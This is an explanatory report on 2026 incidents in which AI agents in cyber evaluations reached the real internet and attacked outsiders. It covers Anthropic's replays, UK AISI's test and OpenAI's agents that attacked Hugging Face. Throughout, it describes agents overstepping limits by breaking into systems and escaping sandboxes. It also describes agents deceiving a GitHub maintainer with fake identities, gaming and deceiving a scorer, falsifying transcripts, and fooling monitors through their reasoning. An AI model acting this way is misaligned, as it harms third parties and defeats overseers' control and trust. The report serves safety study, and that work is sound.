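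Early on, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached showed the year as 2026. A model's training data ends before the model is used, so the correct date can seem to be in the future.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its login details to the model, which used them to enter the firm's live database. The run timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package.

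The third incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target disappeared partway through the exercise because the environment shut machines down after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, decided that the machines it found were other contestants' targets, and broke into one company's systems. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

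In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer solve the exercise. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it got into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's private information. It had reached the internet by the same route that the research model used later, so the route had probably been open for about half a year when Anthropic discovered it.

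None of these attacks took much skill. Anthropic says the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Three of the four models had gotten stuck in the exercise before they attacked outsiders. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Giving models a working way to quit therefore looks like a simple and effective precaution.

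### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The models had orders to attack, their operator had wrongly told them that nothing outside was real, and the newest model had stopped by itself. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment that also blamed the models' behaviour. The assessment found biased reasoning (the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm). Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

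Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a recorded run from a chosen point, change something in the record, and see whether the model acts differently. They repeat this many times because a model can respond differently to the same record.

In one test without resampling, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from its run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the researchers looked at the evidence it read while deciding whether the internet was real. Fresh copies judged 66% of that evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

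These gaps are weaker evidence of bias than they look. The operator had ruled out internet access, which was a good reason to doubt that the internet was real, but the fresh copies did not know this. A sufficiently good replica would also explain all the realistic details, so a model that suspected a replica could not count each detail as separate evidence against one.

Mythos 5's actions are harder to excuse. The researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding details that made the internet look more real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If it had gone ahead only because it thought everything was fake, suspecting that the target was real should have made it more cautious.

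Mythos 5 mostly stopped when the researchers added a line saying that the machine was connected to the public internet. It never again used its original route to publish the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic was glad that the model avoided a target it knew to be real, but concerned that only certainty stopped it. When researchers asked Mythos 5 for the odds that its target was real, it once answered 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when they asked why it was continuing. Anthropic seems right to want the model to stop before it is certain, because even a 5% chance of attacking a stranger is far too high for a practice exercise.

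The assessment also found that instructions lost their effect quickly. When researchers added a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. In July, Anthropic thought clearer limits in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such limits might have stopped Claude from starting, but this result suggests they could have done little once it had started.

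Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it treated the company as real but wrongly assumed that it had permission. It claimed to be authorised in 75% of replays, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. A record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference to its attacks. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading. A direct note from the operator cut that share to zero.

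The research model's decision to stop also looks less encouraging than it did in July. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions brought another independent 5.5% chance, the probability that it would stop within 200 actions would be:

1 − 0.945^20 ≈ 0.68

That would leave about a one in three chance that the model was still attacking. But the chances may not be independent. As Anthropic points out, a model that has reasoned its way into continuing could go on indefinitely.

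Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a model represents internally, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, there was an internal signal that the surroundings were real. One of these tools produces written explanations that can be wrong, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

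Both of Anthropic's explanations are partly right. As Anthropic still believes, the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline. But a misconfiguration cannot explain why one model attacked a company it knew to be real, or why another ignored its own doubts. The September account fits the evidence better, but it rests on a handful of runs, AI systems graded most of the replays, and Anthropic was investigating its own product.

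These conclusions still lack an outside check. Anthropic gave METR access to its staff and transcripts for an initial eight-week investigation, which the two can extend, but METR had not published its findings as of early December 2026. It has published two other reports on Anthropic since September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's own report from August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine it.

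### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see whether they reflected a wider tendency. In one scenario, the model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by leaving the permitted area. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In another scenario, the model could finish ordinary programming work only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

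| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag scenario | Tried to leave its sandbox during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the first scenario. Anthropic also describes it as the most likely to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, but no better than several older models in the first.

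An AI auditor ran the scenarios and actively tried to provoke bad conduct, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in practice, so the percentages don't predict real behaviour. In every run where a model did severe harm, it also wrote, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the entire environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

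The same confusion may begin in training, where models often work on mock websites and applications. Anthropic suggests that this could teach them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. This became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

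Anthropic found that one of its decisions had probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the version without this training because staff found it more usable and alignment tests showed only a small difference. It now considers leaving out the boundary training a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

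### The monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also checked whether its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied closely. The classifiers on its public models, which it switches off for cyber evaluations, would have blocked all three almost immediately because the exercises openly involved hacking.

A more worrying result came from an AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor reads the agent's chain of thought along with its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to judge that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

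Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not solve the problem. In the research model's case, the monitor flagged none of the actions and caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had harmed someone. A developer would do better to run two monitors, one that reads the chain of thought and one that never sees it.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular's other customers had the same problem. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, the firm told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. In OpenAI's account (2026), the name of a fictional target again matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found and used login details for it. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had told the model that it had no internet access.

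OpenAI's model and Opus 4.7 may have attacked the same site. Opus 4.7 found signs of earlier intruders, including a user account with "ctf" in its name, and Anthropic suspects that other AI systems left them. But the signs could equally have come from another run of Opus 4.7, and neither developer names the site.

Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had compromised an outside system during Irregular's tests. By then, an Irregular spokesperson was attributing the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases to the same fault in the test environment. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that the firm would not say whether the fault had affected other customers. In September, Google, another Irregular customer, confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular said that this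 was part of the same issue.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the cases reveal less about AI models than about how developers manage their suppliers. One supplier's mistake can expose many customers at once, as when a firm sent H2N2 influenza to thousands of laboratories in its test samples. The shared fault explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. Opus 4.7 took its internet connection as permission to attack a real company, while the research model stopped once it recognised one. Developers need to fix both how test environments are supplied and how models behave in them.

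### UK AISI's test with deliberate internet access

In late July, UK AISI, which built RepliBench, was running a different kind of test, in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had the developers' classifiers switched off.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run out of 35 (about 3%).

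In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

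The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. UK AISI found that some actions had limited real-world effects but identified no resulting harm. It acknowledged that the margin of safety was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful.

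Some of the runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Because the runs were not independent and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, the 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way if it started afresh.

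UK AISI says that this was not a sandbox escape, because it had intentionally given the agents internet access. The sandbox was meant to separate them from the institute's other systems, and none of them tried to break into those. The distinction is accurate, but the agent still tried to deceive a maintainer. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which is blunt but close to the truth, though the attempts failed.

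The deception sets this case apart from the incidents in Irregular's tests, where Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that UK AISI called this case the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. UK AISI says "potentially" because it cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and its evidence is mixed. Mythos 5 may have taken the maintainer for an actor, as it did with people in some of Anthropic's simulations.

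The institute's mistakes contributed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This was similar to the dead ends in Irregular's exercises, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt did identify the networks the agents could attack and list several systems as off limits, though it did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

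On the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, UK AISI's own general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but they had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

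The test had started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic did not publish its reasons until 30 July. UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and later admitted it had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

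## The July 2026 escape of OpenAI agents and the attack on Hugging Face

The models in Irregular's and UK AISI's tests could already reach the internet. OpenAI designed its July 2026 tests to keep agents offline, but the agents broke through the barriers and attacked Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May, but Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

### The benchmark and the package service

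The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that university researchers published in May 2026. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that it has 898 tasks built from real flaws in popular software. Each task gives the agent a known flaw to turn into a working attack on a practice target. The agent proves success by retrieving a flag, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. The agents were told to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

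Some of the tasks were impossible, because the named flaw could not produce a working attack on that target. The benchmark's makers included them unintentionally, since it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. They estimated that roughly 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) for which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent might have passed an impossible task without using the named flaw.

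The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they all used the same copy of Artifactory, an internal service that OpenAI meant only to supply software packages. Artifactory had internet access and did not hide one user's activity from another, so it connected every sandbox to the internet and to the other sandboxes.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were similar in scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at difficult tasks and to collaborate with other agents.

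### Messages and break-ins from May to early July

The first signs of trouble appeared during training on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files but gave it no internet access. The agent tried to get online by attacking the package service. It failed, but found that it could leave a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file it needed and left a note there asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began adding their own, using the service as a message board.

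On 13 May, about two months before the July attack, an OpenAI agent with approved internet access searched Hugging Face for the same missing file, using a stranger's Hugging Face login that someone had exposed online. OpenAI has found no link between the attack and similar activity by other agents later in May.

By 26 May, agents were exploiting a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and getting online without permission. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model that could read the messages earlier agents had left, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

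On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to take administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and discovered that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call responders had found the central problem 11 days before the next escape began, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

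The run continued until 4 July, when the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. Investigators then found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. They blocked the flaw, removed the shared login from new work, reported the flaw to the service's maker and built a fresh copy of the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

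According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. At least two groups of staff had already seen the board. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a security flaw and fixed it, but did not ask why agents kept looking for flaws.

Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages, but the research model kept what it had learned. It had trained while earlier agents were using the board and getting online. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, so training made such behaviour more likely. Serious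 cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also became more frequent during training.

### The escape of 8 July and the intrusion of 11–13 July

Shortly after midnight on 8 July (all times are in UTC), agents reached the public internet again through the rebuilt package service. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours earlier.

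Agents also found new ways to leave messages in the service. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that others were working in parallel, and posted a request for ideas late that evening. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this new board.

On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of the inner layer of their sandboxes and took control of the virtual machines that contained them. One tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out by exploiting the package service. Agents also took over a test application put online by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

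On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent used a flaw in how Hugging Face processes uploaded data to make one of its servers reveal confidential information. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

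OpenAI (2026) reports that agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. It adds that agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

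Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but the attack was already much weaker by then. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended these runs, but they do not know what. The attack might have gone further if those agents had kept running.

Agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they regained administrator control of the package service. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found tools and key material that the earlier agents had left there, and used them to gain the same control. They then took over a cluster of research machines.

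### Why Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. The company did not know which model was responsible. It had detected the intrusion earlier that week by using AI to pick out suspicious security signals. It found no tampering with its users' public models and datasets, and notified law enforcement.

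Its analysts first tried to examine the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. The safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity around the package service, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of the machine running the service.

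On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its attacker had taken them. Willison says OpenAI realised during this exchange that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this the next day.

The attack was easier to detect at Hugging Face, where nobody should have been breaking into the servers. OpenAI's test was meant to involve hacking, so suspicious activity had an innocent explanation, which may have made it easier for staff to let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on the coding agents its staff used, rather than on tests like this one.

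OpenAI's alert was triggered by the agents' attack on its own systems, which was separate from their attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face might have discovered OpenAI's role instead, since it had found the network name of OpenAI's package service during its investigation.

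Hugging Face did not respond especially quickly either. The agents did most of the damage over a weekend. Hugging Face later improved its alerting so that serious alerts would reach someone within minutes on any day.

### What the agents wanted

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Early commentators, including Willison, thought the attack was an attempt to steal the answers.

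A later investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, reached a different conclusion. They examined the agents' messages and transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, and most of them seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

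Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had used the named flaw. An agent with an impossible task therefore had the right flag but no acceptable explanation of how it got it.

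Agents thought the scorer checked more than the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs that would help. But OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. If the agents had known this, OpenAI would probably have received inflated test scores, and Hugging Face might not have been attacked.

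To study the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or systems the agents could share | 66 |
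| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the practice target | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The table does not rule out OpenAI's first explanation, since 89 agents were also looking for solutions or for records of other attempts. When the AI model was limited to one main reason per agent, it labeled about 60% as looking for the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or records. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives are hard to separate.

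What happened is stronger evidence than the labels. The agents already had the flags, and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI noted in its August summary that agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, but its technical report from the same day still described them as looking for solutions online.

If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, the benchmark's makers could prevent a repeat by storing the answers more securely. But agents trying to find out how a test will judge them have a reason to attack anything that might reveal it, including the developer's own systems.

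### Cooperation and ethical objections

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but they divided up the work on the board. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and became a coordinator, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received assignments that traced back to it. The agents developed rules for sharing resources, such as telling others to hold off or vetoing a plan, but they sometimes ignored these rules and got in one another's way.

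Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. For example, the agents were trying to find out what would happen if a practice target crashed, but an agent that crashed its own target would almost certainly fail. Coordinators looked for agents that had little time left and pressed them to volunteer. Several did, though they would not benefit from the result.

OpenAI believes the agents learned to cooperate in training, where they worked together through an approved tool, and then continued to do so when they were supposed to work alone. This explanation is plausible, but testing it was outside the scope of the investigation.

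Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He was probably right that the agent did not aim to cause damage. Fortune went further and suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence against this, because agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

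Knowing this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One agent refused to take part. A different agent asked the board whether it could use an account it had found on the hacked Modal application to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. In a case described by OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

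No agent alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. A clear way to report problems might help, much as a working way to quit helped in Anthropic's replays. But the agents that considered reporting did not look for a channel, so OpenAI would probably also have to train agents to use one.

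### Falsified transcripts

The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. They found ways to make a transcript show one command when the computer had run another, or to show a false result. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

The agents aimed to deceive the scorer and seldom wrote about hiding from people, although they often tried to get around automated security checks. They also tried to remove earlier evidence of cheating from their transcripts, but the investigators found no sign that any of them succeeded. The investigators' search might have missed a transcript falsified well enough to hide the change.

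The two reports seem to conflict on this point. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The reports may be describing different logs or different attempts. Either way, transcripts are less reliable as evidence when an agent can alter what goes into them, so developers need a separate record that agents cannot access.

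### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. Together these covered only around 30% of the agents' relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, which the investigators tested by tracing 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. They found nearly all of those agents in the set and estimated that it covered a little over 90% of activity on the board.

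The investigators did not discover the successful falsifications until the third visit, so a report based on the original two days would have missed them.

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the early incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's research machines, or the company's response. The investigators did not assess whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances.

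OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's terms. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases others. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they wanted companies to remain willing to invite outsiders, and that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

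The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. Their counts are therefore approximate, and the well-documented sequence of events is more reliable than the summaries of motives and attitudes.

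### Why the safeguards failed together

OpenAI had several safeguards, but most of them depended on the package service. Sandboxes were meant to keep agents apart, and network controls blocked direct internet access, but every agent could use the service, which could go online for them. Once agents could misuse it, they could get around both barriers. The shared drain at Pirbright was a similar weakness, because two laboratories depended on the same pipes for containment.

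The number of agents made any gap easier to find. Suppose that OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a barrier that nearly always stops one agent may not stop thousands. After one agent escaped, the others would normally still have to find their own way out, but here the first to succeed could use the message board to tell the rest how.

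The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to keep searching. Of the tasks they discussed on the board in July, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. Unsolved tasks therefore came up about 47 times as often as the others, allowing for how many there were of each:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer. It had given some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can use, to measure the limits of the agents' abilities. This also gave agents stuck on impossible tasks more time to look for a way out.

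OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that might have stopped the agents' behaviour. It had switched off its classifiers and left out the standard instructions that its coding product gives to models. In preliminary experiments after the incident, those instructions and the product's usual software reduced the tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI could probably have used some of these instructions without spoiling the test, because an agent told to leave other systems alone can still attack its practice target.

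OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI developed this monitoring knowing what had happened, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be harder to recognise. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the people who received one let the run continue.

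### No evidence that weights left

There is no public evidence that any model's weights left OpenAI. The agents are known to have taken data, code and credentials from Hugging Face. The investigators did not list copying weights or avoiding shutdown among the agents' motives, and some agents knowingly risked ending their own runs to help others, which is hard to reconcile with self-preservation.

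However, the outside investigation offers limited reassurance about the weights because it covered events only up to 13 July, and the agents gained their most powerful access to OpenAI's own research machines on 19 July.

After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the research model's weights and restricted access to them. It also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

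## Harm from models used inside companies before release

OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Holding back a model keeps the public from using it, but the developer's staff and automated systems may already use it every day. This internal deployment can harm outsiders, as that attack did, and can also damage the company's own work.

### What internal models can reach

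An agent working for its developer often has access that customers' agents lack. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. A model doing this work helps build and check the systems that are supposed to contain it.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may push companies to delegate most of their software research to AI agents. People would then see less of what the agents do and take longer to discover accidents and sabotage.

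Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also rates catastrophe from customers' use of a misaligned model as unlikely compared with catastrophe from internal use. Zvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the subjects covered.

### The argument for earlier precautions

Companies test the safety of most products, such as cars and toys, just before they go on sale, because the main risk is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is not enough for powerful AI, because a model can hurt people who never use it. A test just before release comes too late if someone has already stolen the weights, an employee has misused the model, or an agent has misbehaved during training or internal use.

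METR compared AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens and must take precautions long before there is a product to sell. The Brucella outbreak in Lanzhou fits this comparison well, because testing the finished vaccine would not have protected the people the factory infected.

Some of the risk begins as soon as the model exists, because someone could steal its weights even if the company stops its staff from using it. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast what a model would be able to do before training it, and to secure their existing weights before building anything more powerful. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also called for monitoring, public disclosure of safety policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

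Three months later, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) made a related argument about incentives. It predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could, and might never release some of them. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a model that can do their work may be worth more as a researcher than as a product. Keeping it internal also hides it from competitors and outside oversight.

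Stix and colleagues were particularly worried that a misaligned model might escape control while helping to develop its successors, or that a company might gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. They found little governance of internal deployment and urged policymakers to act before such systems arrived.

So far, companies have used their best models internally first, but they have released some of them. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased, but the company considered it only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, which it had released. Competition for customers still gives companies a strong reason to sell what they build. However, even a short period of internal use can be dangerous, as OpenAI found.

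### The model that OpenAI paused

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing guess about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) revealed that the same model had got around internal controls and that the company had paused its use.

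In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for entries on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and submitted its entry publicly. Earlier models had given up at that step.

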